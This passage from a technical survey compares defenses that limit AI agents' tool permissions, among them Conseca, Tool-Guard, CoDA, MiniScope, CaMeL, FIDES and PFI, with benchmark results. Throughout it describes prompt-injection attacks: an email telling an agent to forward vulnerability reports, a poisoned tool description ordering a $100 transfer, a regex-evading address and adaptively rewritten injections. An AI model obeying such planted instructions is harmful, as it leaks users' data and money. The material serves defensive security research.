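Much of the work on choosing tools is about saving space in the model's input rather than stopping attackers. A model has to read a description of every tool it might call, and hundreds of descriptions leave little room for anything else. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) estimates this overhead for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The descriptions of 150 tools take up an estimated 105,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. If the agent instead starts with two general tools, one that fetches a description and one that runs a named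 tool, and uses five of the 150, the estimated total is 3,670 tokens. For a catalogue of more than 500 tools, the estimate is over 350,000 tokens with every description loaded and 5,770 with the two general tools.

A tool filter would bring some of the same savings. If an agent with those 150 tools calls its model five times during a task, and the model rereads every description each time, it reads 525,000 tokens of descriptions. With a filter that reads the full list once and leaves five tools of 700 tokens each, the total would be 105,000 + 5 × 3,500 = 122,500 tokens.

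Loading descriptions on demand saves more, but it doesn't by itself reduce what the agent may do. The agent in our example could start with no email tools in view, read the stranger's message, fetch the description of `send_email` and run it. Loading on demand improves security only if the system separately limits which tools the agent may fetch.

In *Parallax* (2026), the agent begins with one tool, which loads groups of other tools, and a list of what the groups contain. An attacker who takes over the agent can misuse only the groups loaded at that moment, so if the agent loaded no groups to write a summary, the attacker has none to misuse. But because the agent loads the groups itself, a planted instruction could presumably get it to load another group first. A filter that fixes the list of tools in advance prevents this. *Parallax* presents loading on demand as a way to shrink the attack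 surface before a separate validation stage, so it doesn't depend on loading alone.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) observes that researchers have studied which tools to show an agent mainly as a retrieval and pruning problem, without considering how dangerous each tool is. It proposes treating the visible tools as the agent's standing authority and granting risky ones only when the task requires them and the agent is authorized to use them. A filter could then allow calendar lookups readily but restrict payments, whereas AgentDojo's prompt selects tools only by relevance.

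None of AgentDojo's suites is large enough to show how well a filter works on a catalogue of hundreds of tools. Picking two tools out of 28 is much easier than picking two out of 500, where several may do nearly the same thing and the request may not indicate which one holds the user's data.

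## How does a separate model write the policy before the agent starts?

A policy-writing model can let an agent email only colleagues, because it also writes conditions on each tool's arguments. A tool filter can only allow or remove `send_email` as a whole. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents an example called Conseca, a Google research prototype that writes a new policy for every request.

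### From request to rules

Conseca's prototype protects a simple agent on a Linux computer. The agent handles files and email by writing commands, such as `send_email` followed by a sender, a recipient, a subject and a body. Conseca adds one function that writes a policy when a request arrives and another that checks each command before it runs.

1. A language model receives the user's request, the trusted context, the documentation for every tool and a few example policies that show what good output looks like.
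2. For each kind of tool call, the model outputs three things: whether the agent may make the call at all during this task, a condition the arguments must meet, and a reason in plain language.
3. When the agent proposes a command, the enforcer looks up the call and compares each argument with its condition, which is a regular expression (a pattern for matching text).
4. If everything matches, the command runs. Otherwise the enforcer returns the refusal and the written reason to the agent, which can try something else. After ten failures in a row the agent gives up.

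Ideally, a security expert would write each policy by hand, but nobody can do that for every request an assistant receives, so Tsai and Bagdasarian use a language model instead. Ordinary code checks the commands, since that needs no judgment.

The returned reason helps an honest agent correct itself, but an agent following a planted instruction can also learn from it which conditions its next attempt must meet. The agent still can't get past the policy this way, though it may find the most harmful permitted call sooner.

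### A policy for urgent work email

The paper's worked example starts from a user, Alice, who asks the agent to get her unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. The trusted context consists of her username and a list of email addresses and usernames. In simplified form, the model's policy is:

```
send_email
  allowed:    yes
  sender:     must contain "alice"
  recipient:  must contain "@work.com"
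  subject:    must contain "urgent"
  reason:     Urgent emails need replies. Alice must be the
              sender, the recipient must be on the list of
              work contacts, and the subject must say "urgent".
```

delete_email
  allowed:    no
  reason:     This task deletes nothing.
```

The recipient condition provides most of the protection. The subject condition adds little, because the agent writes the subject and a fooled agent can include the word "urgent". It can also block legitimate replies. For example, "Re: Server down" would fail the check until the agent added the word. No condition covers the body of the email, so the agent could send a colleague anything it has read.

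The recipient condition is meant to limit the agent to people on Alice's list of work contacts, but its pattern accepts any address at work.com. It would also accept `mallory@work.com.example.net`, because the check looks for the pattern anywhere in the text. An attacker can easily set up an address like that.

This matters because the readable reasons are Conseca's main safeguard against bad policies. Developers can ask users to approve a policy before the agent starts, or log it for a later audit. Most users can't read regular expressions, so a user approving this policy would rely on the reason, which describes a stricter rule than the one the enforcer applies. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, perhaps automated ones, to make sure that reasons and conditions match, and suggest that a more structured format could let software check this.

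### What the policy-writing model may read

The agent reads the contents of emails and files, but the policy-writing model never receives them. Some other defenses keep untrusted content away from the planning model, which requires redesigning the agent. Conseca isolates only the policy-writing model, so a developer can add it to an existing agent with few changes.

Given this isolation, Tsai and Bagdasarian claim that no tool call will run outside the current task's policy. The claim assumes that the user's request and the trusted context are clean, that the policy-writing model and the enforcer work as intended, and that the developer connected them to the agent correctly. The claim doesn't imply that the policy is good.

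They name two fundamental limits on policy quality. First, a policy can only be as good as the model's understanding of the user's preferences, social norms and the steps the task requires. Second, the model sees only trusted context, so it can't predict actions that depend on untrusted data. Their example is a request to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, which also defeats a tool filter for the same reason.

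A developer can ease the second limit by letting the model read more data that the developer trusts. If the model can read the addresses in a company's monitored email domain, it can restrict the agent to `myteam@work.com` instead of allowing the whole domain. But an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction, so trusting addresses from outside the company would give strangers a way to influence the policy.

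The prototype trusts the user's email addresses and email categories, along with the names of all files and folders. File names seem the riskiest. One test task asks the agent to copy email attachments into folders in the user's home directory, and the sender of an attachment chooses its name. After that task, a stranger's file name would be part of the trusted context for the next request. The paper suggests cleaning up tool outputs before trusting them, or asking the user, but the prototype does neither.

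### What the test measured

Tsai and Bagdasarian wrote 20 tasks that require several tool calls and some judgment, such as emailing a backup of "important" files. They ran each task five times under each policy, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the agent's model.

| Policy | Tasks completed, average of five trials | Blocked the planted request? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 of 20 | No |
| Static permissive: everything except deletion | 12.2 of 20 | No |
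| Conseca | 12.0 of 20 | Yes |
| Static restrictive: no changes of any kind | 0.0 of 20 | Yes |

Conseca and the permissive policy differed by one run out of 100, and the agent usually completed the same 12 tasks under both. It failed two tasks that it could do without a policy, both of which involve writing notes or summaries of emails to a file. According to the paper, the policies blocked steps the tasks didn't strictly need, such as creating an empty file first, and the basic agent couldn't find another way.

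That explanation fits Conseca but not the permissive policy, which should allow an agent to create a file. The permissive policy also forbids deletion, yet the agent completed a task to remove duplicate files under it. Either the agent found another way to remove the files, or the success check didn't cover them. The completion figures are therefore only a rough guide.

The agent failed the other six tasks even without a policy, four of them because it ran past a limit of 100 commands. One of those four tasks was to go through unread work email, respond to anything urgent and file the messages away. That task is nearly the same as Alice's request, so the test gives no evidence that an agent can finish such a task under a policy like hers.

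The security test consisted of one email in which an employee asks the reader to forward all emails about urgent security vulnerabilities to `employee@work.com`. The unprotected agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorize email. Conseca blocked the forwarding for every task except the one in which the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

This shows that the mechanism can tell a categorizing task from a forwarding one. But the researchers tried only one attack, with one wording and one goal, so the result can't establish an attack success rate. They also didn't adapt the email to Conseca, for example by hiding an instruction in a file name.

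Alice's policy shows how much the result depends on which task is paired with which attack. Forwarding the vulnerability emails could satisfy all three of its conditions, because the sender would be Alice, the recipient would have a work.com address and the subject could easily contain "urgent". The test tasks also include emailing a blog post to coworkers, and the paper doesn't explain which condition stopped the forwarding in that task.

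### Code or a model as the enforcer

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has an enforcer much like Conseca's. According to the *Policy engine* page of its documentation, each rule matches calls by tool name and, optionally, by a regular expression over the arguments. The rule then allows the call, denies it or asks the user, and a denial can include a message explaining why. By default, the agent may read files without asking but must ask before it writes them or runs shell commands.

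In Gemini CLI, users and administrators write the rules themselves, in files, and the same rules apply to every request until someone edits them. That makes the engine closer to the static policies in the Conseca test, though it can also ask the user, which is useful. An administrator's rule always overrides a user's. A task-derived policy could rank below such rules, so that a badly inferred policy could never permit something the company forbids. Tsai and Bagdasarian likewise expect developers to combine generated policies with hand-written ones, and with user confirmation for risky actions such as unlocking a door.

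A developer could instead have a model judge each call against the policy. In Conseca's published design, a model writes the rules and code enforces them. *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly cites Conseca as a system that needs a model to enforce its policy at run time.

A model that judges calls has to read their arguments, which may contain untrusted text that the policy-writing model avoids. An attacker's email body could claim, for example, that the user has already approved the message. The judge might also decide differently about two identical calls, and it would add a model call to every step. However, it could recognize that "Re: Server down" is a reply to an urgent email, which Alice's pattern can't.

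### Poisoned tool descriptions

Conseca also trusts the documentation of every tool. That was safe in the test because the tools were standard Linux commands and the researchers' own email program, but it is less safe when an agent uses tools from strangers.

*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that use these descriptions. In its example, the description of `get_balance`, a harmless tool for looking up an account balance, includes a fake security protocol that tells the model to transfer $100 to the attacker's account before using the tool. The agent may then call the genuine `send_money` tool, and the attack can work even if the agent never calls `get_balance`.

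If the policy-writing model treated the fake protocol as genuine, it could write a rule that allows the transfer, and the enforcer would then apply that rule correctly. The written reason might help, since a user who asked about a restaurant bill would probably notice a rule about a $100 security verification.

Shi and colleagues tested such attacks on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent. They poisoned about 40% of the tools in each suite, choosing ones that agents rarely use. They tested Progent and DRIFT, which generate policies as Conseca does, but not Conseca itself. For these two, they added text to the tool descriptions to mislead the policy generators. Each cell below gives the figure without the defense, then with it.

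| Defense | Attack success rate | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| Tool filter | 42.3% → 10.3% | 78.4% → 69.1% |
| Progent | 32.0% → 19.6% | 73.2% → 43.3% |
| DRIFT | 20.6% → 24.7% | 76.3% → 68.0% |
| Tool-Guard | 43.3% → 2.1% | 76.3% → 72.2% |

DRIFT's apparent increase is only four more successful attacks, since the percentages match whole numbers out of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. The comparison favors the tool filter because its descriptions contained no text written to fool it. Even so, neither policy-generating system came close to stopping the attack.

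Tool-Guard, the researchers' own defense, uses "isolated planning", which aims to stop one tool's description from influencing the agent's use of another. It keeps two lists of tools, "influenced" and "others", and every tool starts in "others". Suppose the poisoned `get_balance` description leads the agent to propose a transfer with `send_money`. Before the transfer runs, one model check tests whether the tool fits the user's task and the steps so far, and another tests whether the arguments come from the request or from earlier results.

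The attacker's account number should fail the second check. Tool-Guard then moves `send_money` to the influenced list and has the agent plan again. From then on, the agent considers each list separately. When it considers `send_money`, it no longer sees the description of `get_balance`, so nothing prompts it to propose the transfer. If the user later needs a real payment, `send_money` is still available.

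The checks seem to provide nearly all the security. When Shi and colleagues removed the lists and kept only the checks, the attack success rate stayed at 2.1%, but benign utility fell from 72.2% to 55.7%. The lists therefore mainly help the agent recover after a refusal. It is also unclear how isolated the planning was. The paper describes two separate queries to the model, one per list, but the printed prompt contains both lists and tells the model to choose from only one, so a poisoned description would still be in the prompt.

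The paper also states that the checks never read poisoned descriptions, yet the printed prompt for the first check includes the description of the tool under review. This does no harm when the attacker has poisoned a different tool. In a separate test, the researchers poisoned the most-used tools, and attack success stayed in the low single digits. They also had software repeatedly rewrite the poisoned text to get past the checks, and the best version succeeded on 2 of 97 tasks with the smaller GPT-4o mini. Tool-Guard took about 3.7 times as long per task as the undefended agent.

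Tool-Guard protects the agent's planning, but not a separate model that writes the policy. That model could similarly write the rules for `send_money` without seeing any other tool's description, although Shi and colleagues did not try this. This would stop the description of `get_balance` from affecting the payment rule, but writing a policy for a task with several steps may require knowing how the tools work together. A simpler precaution is to show the model only descriptions that the developer has written or reviewed.

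### Enforcing the policy while the agent writes

Conseca accepts or refuses each command after the agent has finished writing it. Policy-Constrained Diffusion Agents (CoDA), a system by Cardei and colleagues, instead applies the policy while the model is writing. CoDA works with diffusion language models, which start with a noisy version of the whole text and revise all of it over many steps. Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time.

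At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible tokens at every position. CoDA takes the most likely ones as a provisional draft and looks for tool names and sensitive arguments in it. Where the draft breaks the policy, CoDA replaces the model's probabilities with the closest ones that comply, using a standard measure of the distance between distributions (KL divergence). For a single token with a fixed set of allowed values, the result is

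new probability of v = P(v) / (total P of all allowed values)

for an allowed value v, and zero for anything else. Suppose the model gives Eve 0.90, Alice 0.06 and Bob 0.04 as the recipient, and the policy allows Alice and Bob. Their new probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Names often take several tokens, so CoDA keeps a tree of complete allowed values. This prevents it from combining the start of "Alice" with the end of "Bob". The model then continues revising from the corrected draft and can adjust the rest of the command to match.

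A separate model still writes the policy, using only the request, the tool descriptions and a menu of restrictions. It picks which tools to allow and which restrictions to switch on, and code fills in the values. For a request to refund a particular bank account, Claude Opus 5 allowed only the tools for viewing transactions and sending money, and it switched on the restriction that limits payments to the account named in the request. Writing a policy took 5 to 9 seconds on average and cost about 1 to 4 cents, depending on the model.

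This test used an adaptive attacker, which the Conseca test did not. A search program rewrote each planted instruction up to 100 times, based on how the defended agent responded. On AgentDojo's Slack suite, 5.3% of the fixed attacks and 95.2% of the adapted ones succeeded against undefended DiffusionGemma, a Google diffusion model. The table gives DiffusionGemma's results against adapted attacks. Its ranges cover policies written by GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5.

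| Suite | Attack success, no policy | Attack success, model-written policy | Utility under attack, no policy | Utility under attack, model-written policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 95.2% | 0% | 62.9% | 48.1–51.9% |
| Workspace | 28.6% | 0% | 50.0% | 45.8–54.2% |
| Travel | 74.1% | 0% | 25.2% | 60.0–65.7% |
| Banking | 77.8% | 9.0–12.5% | 54.2% | 50.7–54.9% |

Human-checked policies brought attack success to zero in every suite. The researchers revised these policies over several rounds, partly by testing them, and present them as an upper limit on what a policy can do. In the banking suite, the agent completed fewer tasks under the human-checked policies, with utility under attack at 44.4%. The figures for model-written policies in the Slack suite seem to correspond to 13 or 14 successes in 27 cases, so small differences in utility there mean little.

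The banking result probably reflects the second of Conseca's limits. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the request contains no account number. CoDA then drops its restriction on recipients, so the agent can pay anyone. A guardrail that relied on a model to recognize attacks let through 6.3% of attacks in banking, fewer than the model-written policies did.

Cardei and colleagues also applied the human-checked policies only at the last revision step, when the text was otherwise finished. Under adapted attacks, utility fell from 66.7% to 35.5% in Slack and from 44.4% to zero in banking. This shows that a diffusion model needs time to adjust to a correction, but not that CoDA is better than an outside enforcer like Conseca's, which returns a reason and lets the agent try again.

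Correcting a call can also be worse than refusing it. If a planted instruction makes the agent start a message to Eve when only Alice is allowed, CoDA steers the recipient towards Alice, who may then receive a message the user never asked for. An outside enforcer would have blocked the call. CoDA also needs access to the model's probabilities at every step, which developers who use a model through a company's API usually don't have.

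## How detailed should the inferred permissions be?

A tool filter decides which tools an agent may use, and Conseca and CoDA also restrict the arguments it may pass to them. An even more detailed policy can name the files and sites the agent may access, or the recipients that may receive each piece of data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that designers must define least privilege at several levels, from the list of visible tools to the data a tool returns. A one-sentence request rarely contains this much detail, so the rest has to come from another source.

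Here is a policy for "Summarize my unread email and post the summary to my Slack" at four levels of detail, each adding to the one before.

```
Whole tools
  allow  read_email, post_slack

Argument values
  allow  read_email  if folder = "inbox" and status = "unread"
  allow  post_slack  if channel = the user's own direct messages

Named resources
  read   the 14 messages that were unread when the user asked
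  write  the user's direct messages in the company workspace
  (whichever tool the agent uses)

Data flows
  text from the 14 messages may go only to the user's direct messages
  text from the 14 messages may not choose a tool or a channel
```

### Whole tools and permission scopes

The list of tools works like a tool filter, with the same information and the same mistakes. It blocks the stranger's request to forward the inbox because `send_email` isn't on the list.

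Real services don't grant access one tool at a time. Most use OAuth, a standard that lets an app act on a user's account without learning the password. The app asks for scopes, each of which authorizes a set of operations. Gmail has 79 operations and 10 scopes, according to *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), so an agent that needs one operation usually gets others with it.

MiniScope, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, and IBM Research, looks for the narrowest set of scopes that covers an agent's plan. The agent first lists the calls it intends to make. MiniScope uses each service's documentation to find the scopes that would authorize each call, and weights every scope by the number of operations it authorizes. A solver then finds the set with the lowest total weight that covers every planned call.

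Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant more access than necessary. Suppose a plan has two calls, and their narrowest scopes authorize 6 and 7 operations. If a third scope authorizes 8 operations, including both calls, the solver chooses it because 8 is less than the other two scopes' total of 13. Such choices are common, since 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations can be authorized in more than one way.

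MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scopes the agent doesn't already have, whether once, for the session, or permanently. It checks every later call against the approved scopes. The solver and the checks added only 1–6% to the running time.

Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with language models given the same plan and table of scopes. For plans that used several apps, the scopes GPT-5 chose authorized 1.12 times as many operations as the solver's, and those Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose authorized 1.47 times as many. Models made most of their mistakes on services such as Google Calendar, whose scopes overlap and nest, and few or none on Dropbox. The solver could not do worse than the models because its answers were used as the correct ones. Still, the test shows that software should do this lookup once it has the plan.

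The researchers also checked the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested when users connected outside services, and found six connectors that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only tools for reading email, which needed 32 operations, but it requested scopes that allowed 50, including changing and deleting email.

However, MiniScope's solver finds the smallest scopes for whatever the agent plans to do, not for what the task needs. The agent may already have read the stranger's message when it writes the plan. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a reply to an email, and the email tells the agent to delete it afterwards. MiniScope then asks the user for permission to send and delete messages, and a user who expects a question about sending has to notice the word "delete".

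A task may have no single smallest set of scopes. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined Microsoft's and Google's tables of the permissions that authorize each operation. For 30–33% of the tasks he built from Microsoft's table, and 3.2% of those from Google's, at least two sufficient grants were minimal and neither contained the other. He generated the tasks from the tables' own groupings, so the percentages don't show how often a working agent would encounter the problem.

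For example, either of two scopes is enough to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. One authorizes 286 operations across 10 services, including some that change data. The other authorizes 565 read-only operations across 27 services. MiniScope would select the first because its cost function counts operations regardless of what they do. A company that worries more about damage than disclosure would prefer the second. Xu proposes that systems show the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

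### Argument values

Conseca's conditions and Progent's rules work at this level and can block a post to the wrong channel. A tool list would let the post through, and so would a scope, because Slack's standard permission for sending messages typically covers everyone in the workspace, as Zhu and colleagues note.

The policy-writing model can restrict an argument to fixed values or to a pattern. Fixed values suit arguments that name something, such as a channel, a folder or an account number. Patterns help when the model can't know the exact value, but they are easy to get wrong, as with Conseca's pattern for work addresses.

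Permissions that restrict argument values need information beyond the request. The model can turn "my Slack" into a channel identifier using the user's account settings, if the developer counts those as trusted context. When the value lies in untrusted content, such as a bill, the model has to either leave the argument unrestricted, as CoDA does, or block a payment the user wants. It can also misread a clear request, for example by setting `status = "unread"` when the user wanted a message they had already opened.

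Zhu and colleagues considered limiting Slack messages to the recipient in the agent's plan, but left this as an optional extension. They feared that users who have to approve every recipient would start approving requests without reading them.

Both methods are hard to apply to the body of a message, since nobody can specify the wording of a summary in advance. A pattern could limit its length or forbid links, but a summary that includes the stranger's phone number would still pass. A stricter pattern would reject legitimate summaries, and neither pattern could detect whether the text contains something the recipient shouldn't see.

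A model could judge the text instead. *MasDrift* (2026) includes a checker that compares a call's object, content, operation and recipient with the scope of the rule for that tool. It returns "match", "mismatch" or "uncertain". If the checking model fails, the result counts as uncertain, not as permission. An "uncertain" verdict lets another component or the user decide. But like any model that judges calls, the checker may read the stranger's text.

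### Named resources

A rule about a tool's arguments applies only to that tool. If the agent also has a browser, the rule on `post_slack` doesn't stop it from opening Slack's website and posting in another channel. A rule about the channel itself would apply to both tools.

Browser agents especially need permissions set by site, because their tool calls are mostly clicks and keystrokes. A click's arguments may be just two screen coordinates, which give a policy almost nothing to restrict.

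*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google's design limits the sites its Chrome agent can use according to the user's task. The planning model proposes origins, which are roughly individual websites, and a separate gating function decides which are relevant to the task. The agent may read pages from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. Embedded content from any other origin, such as an advertisement, never reaches the model.

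The gating function doesn't see web content, so text on a page can't directly influence whether it adds another site to the list. When the agent tries to visit a new origin, a model that sees only information about the proposed action decides whether the visit is relevant. An agent could also leak data by putting it in a web address, so a fixed check restricts the addresses it generates to known public ones. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and tries to ask before the agent makes purchases or sends messages.

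Site limits should stop a malicious recipe page from sending the agent to the user's open mailbox, since a shopping task doesn't need the mailbox. They would protect less in the email summary task. Opening a message in webmail usually takes a click, so the mail site would have to be read-writable, and the agent could then also press "Forward". Slack's site would have to be read-writable too, with every channel on it. Site limits are coarser here than a rule about one argument, although they apply to far more of what the agent does.

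Google's first version was also simpler than the design. Parker writes that Google initially tracked only the read-writable set and would tune the gating to reduce friction. Until Google adds the read-only set, the agent can read sites it doesn't need, though it can't click or type on them. The University of Washington paper *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* describes an attack that used OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser to steal data from one site through another. It reports that the preconditions for the same theft also exist in Chrome with Gemini if a prompt injection succeeds.

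Files are the equivalent unit for a coding agent. CapScope, the system in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), works with an open-source coding agent called Pi. CapScope starts from a prediction of the files and commands the task needs, made before any text from the repository is available. Ordinary software checks the prediction and turns it into a limit on permissions for the whole task. Any sub-agent's permissions must stay within that limit.

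Predicting permissions before the agent reads the repository protects the prediction from instructions planted there, but "fix the login bug" doesn't identify the faulty file, and finding it requires reading the repository. CapScope reduces this problem for sub-agents by adding reads within the repository that a permission request left out. That seems sensible, since reading a project's own code does little harm if the agent can't send it anywhere. It is harder to predict which files the agent will need to change, and the agent can't fix the bug if its write permissions omit the faulty file.

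### Data flows

Suppose "my Slack" meant a team channel, and one of the 14 unread messages is from HR about someone's salary. The first three levels allow the agent both to read that message and to post to that channel, so they would not stop it from sending the salary to the whole team.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses `send_email` to illustrate why a policy has to take into account where data came from. A call may be safe when the email body depends only on a public document, and unsafe when it depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file, yet the two calls can look identical.

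An early way to limit such leaks was to keep unneeded data from the agent. In AirGapAgent (2024), a trusted model decides which of the user's personal data a task needs, and only that data reaches the agent that deals with outsiders. An agent booking a restaurant might receive the user's name and phone number but not their medical history. *ToolMinimize* (2026) intercepts outgoing tool calls and rewrites them to remove unnecessary personal data. Neither idea would help much with the email summary, because an agent has to read all the messages to summarize them.

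CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, lets one model plan and another read. The first sees the user's request but no untrusted content, and turns the request into a program. For the email summary, the program might be:

```
emails  = read_email(folder="inbox", status="unread")
summary = ask_reader("Summarize these messages", emails)
post_slack(channel=my_direct_messages, text=summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. After the first line, it stores the 14 messages and records that they came from the mailbox. The planning model never receives them. The second line sends them to the reader, a model with no tools. Even if the stranger's message causes the reader to try to forward the inbox, the reader can only return text, which the interpreter records as derived from the mailbox.

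Before running the last line, the interpreter checks the origin of each argument. The channel came from the request, so the stranger didn't choose it. The text came from the mailbox, and a rule allows mailbox text to go to the user's own messages, so the interpreter runs the line. If the line posted to a team channel instead of `my_direct_messages`, the same check could stop the salary from reaching the team.

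The program is itself a very narrow policy, since the agent can make only the calls written in it. Like the tool filter, it has trouble with "Do what Dana asks in her latest email", because the planning model writes the program without reading any email. The stranger can also still distort the summary.

### FIDES and the price of hiding data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that also keeps untrusted text away from the planning model, but lets the model choose its tool calls one at a time. Every piece of data has an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists the people who may read it. Data derived from several sources is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read every source may read it.

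For example, suppose Dana's message has the readers {user, Dana, Omar} and the salary message has {user, personnel}. A summary of both has the readers

{user, Dana, Omar} ∩ {user, personnel} = {user}.

FIDES would allow a post to the user's direct messages, since the user is the only reader there. It would block a post to a channel with Dana and Omar, even if the summary left the salary out, because the software can't determine which messages influenced the model's words. One restricted email therefore makes the whole summary impossible to share.

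A second rule allows consequential actions, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the choice. To follow this rule, FIDES hides untrusted results in named variables. The planning model can pass a variable to another tool without seeing its contents, much as the CaMeL program passes `emails`.

FIDES can also reveal a small amount of untrusted data to the planning model. Suppose the user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. A second model without tools reads the emails and may answer the planning model only "yes" or "no". If the answer is "yes", the second model extracts the date, time and participants into fixed fields for the calendar tool. An attacker can't fit an instruction into a yes-or-no answer, but can still put a false meeting in the calendar because the user asked the agent to create events from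 emails.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table compares the benign utility of an ordinary agent, the same agent with the policy checks but no hidden variables, and FIDES with the checks.

| Suite | No defense | Checks only | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
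| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The paper's headline figure compares FIDES with a basic agent that has the same policy checks, and FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks. The simple average completion rate over the four suites is 84% with no defense, 42% with checks only and 50% with FIDES. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, the advantage over the basic agent with checks grew to 16 points. In travel, FIDES completed 68% of tasks with o1 and 41% with GPT-4o, so some of the loss came from GPT-4o handling variables badly.

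Much of the rest came from tasks in which the agent's next step depends on the data. The researchers count about 43% of tasks in the banking and Slack suites as this type, but only 5% in workspace. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy deliberately blocks.

By AgentDojo's count, 160 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent and 3 against FIDES with its checks. The researchers inspected the cases by hand and reduced these counts to 152 and 0. Their recount excludes attacks the policies permit, such as a planted instruction to post a Slack message without a link, so the zero means that no attack violated the policies. When FIDES hid data but ran no checks, 21 attacks succeeded, about the same as the 20 that succeeded against the tool filter.

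FIDES also doesn't track what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of calls. If an agent posts to one channel when a secret figure is high and to another when it is low, anyone who sees both channels can infer something about the figure. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter rule would forbid nearly every public action once the agent had read anything secret.

### Prompt Flow Integrity and the user's approval

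*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) presents PFI, a system that asks the user about risky data flows instead of blocking them. PFI has a trusted agent with full access to the tools and an untrusted agent with little or no access. The trusted agent receives untrusted data only as an identifier such as `#DATA0`. If the data has to be read, the untrusted agent reads it.

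For the email summary, the trusted agent would get the messages as `#DATA0`, ask the untrusted agent for a summary and receive it as `#DATA1`. When the trusted agent tried to post `#DATA1` to Slack, PFI would show the user the text, its source and its destination, and ask for approval, unless someone had marked posting to Slack as harmless. If the task required following instructions in an email, PFI would ask whether the user fully trusted those instructions.

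Without a defense, GPT-4o completed 81% of AgentDojo's user tasks, but only 12% without falling for an attack. With PFI, it completed 62% safely, and the share of tasks that some attack compromised fell from 81% to zero. Kim and colleagues counted an attack as unsuccessful whenever PFI raised an alert, because the user might refuse. The zero figure therefore holds only if users refuse every bad request, and the researchers warn that users may approve alerts blindly for convenience.

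PFI raised 1.49 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asked about every call. PFI took 63% longer than the undefended agent and used 91% more tokens. In tasks that only the undefended agent completed, the researchers attributed 76% of the failures to models misusing identifiers or writing poor questions for the untrusted agent. Newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes, since all the models tested were from 2024.

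### Who writes the labels and rules

A request usually gives the purpose of a task and often where the result should go, but it doesn't include the facts that a data-flow policy depends on, such as which senders to trust or who may read a salary email.

A developer can derive part of this from existing records. Costa and colleagues took an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, and they note that mail servers can authenticate sender addresses. For integrity, they marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. This gave a clear baseline for the test, but the developer of a real assistant doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will target. If the developer overlooks one, FIDES will treat the attacker's text as trusted.

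By default, PFI treats all tool results as untrusted and gives the untrusted agent no privileges. Tool developers can mark particular sources as trusted or particular operations as harmless, and users can choose to trust a source once, always or never. Kim and colleagues wrote these settings by hand for the benchmarks. Choosing "always" also applies to later tasks, so a user who does so hastily can gradually undo the protection.

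Palumbo and colleagues have people write formal rules, or describe them in ordinary language for their system, FORGE, to translate. A rule can block any external message that depends on both untrusted and sensitive data, however many steps separate the data from the message. The guarantee assumes the finished policy matches what the user intended. A language model could draft such rules from the request, but it would have to guess who counts as external and what counts as sensitive.

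Data-flow rules are much more practical for a company assistant than for a personal one, because an employer may already classify its documents and keep lists of who can open them. It can reuse those records as confidentiality labels. A personal assistant will usually do better with fixed recipients and named resources, because the user can easily check a rule like "post only to your own direct messages." For the email summary, that rule already keeps other people from seeing the inbox contents, and the reader labels would add protection only if the user had meant a shared channel.

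## How can the policy change as the task unfolds?

A policy fixed at the start, like Conseca's, works poorly for requests that don't reveal what the agent will have to do, such as one to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A model could revise the policy after reading the list, but the list is untrusted content, so anyone who can write to it, or to anything else the agent reads, could influence the policy.

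Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sort requests in *AutoDojo* by how much the user leaves open. A fully specified request gives the action and its details. A "param-open" request gives the action but leaves details to a document, such as "Pay the bill in this file". An "action-open" request, like the one about the to-do list, names no action. Across the defenses they tested, attacks succeeded far more often on action-open requests than on the others. They also note that people typically don't fully specify what they want when they use agents.

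### How Progent writes and revises a policy

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025; since revised) lets a model propose changes to the policy, while ordinary software controls which changes take effect automatically.

A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool and can set conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum amount, a list of accepted values or a regular expression. The enforcer checks the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. It can respond to a blocked call by stopping the agent, asking the user or returning an error message. In the experiments, it returned the reason for the block and a reminder of the user's task so that the agent could continue.

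A language model writes the first policy from the request and the tool descriptions. After each tool call, Progent decides whether to change it.

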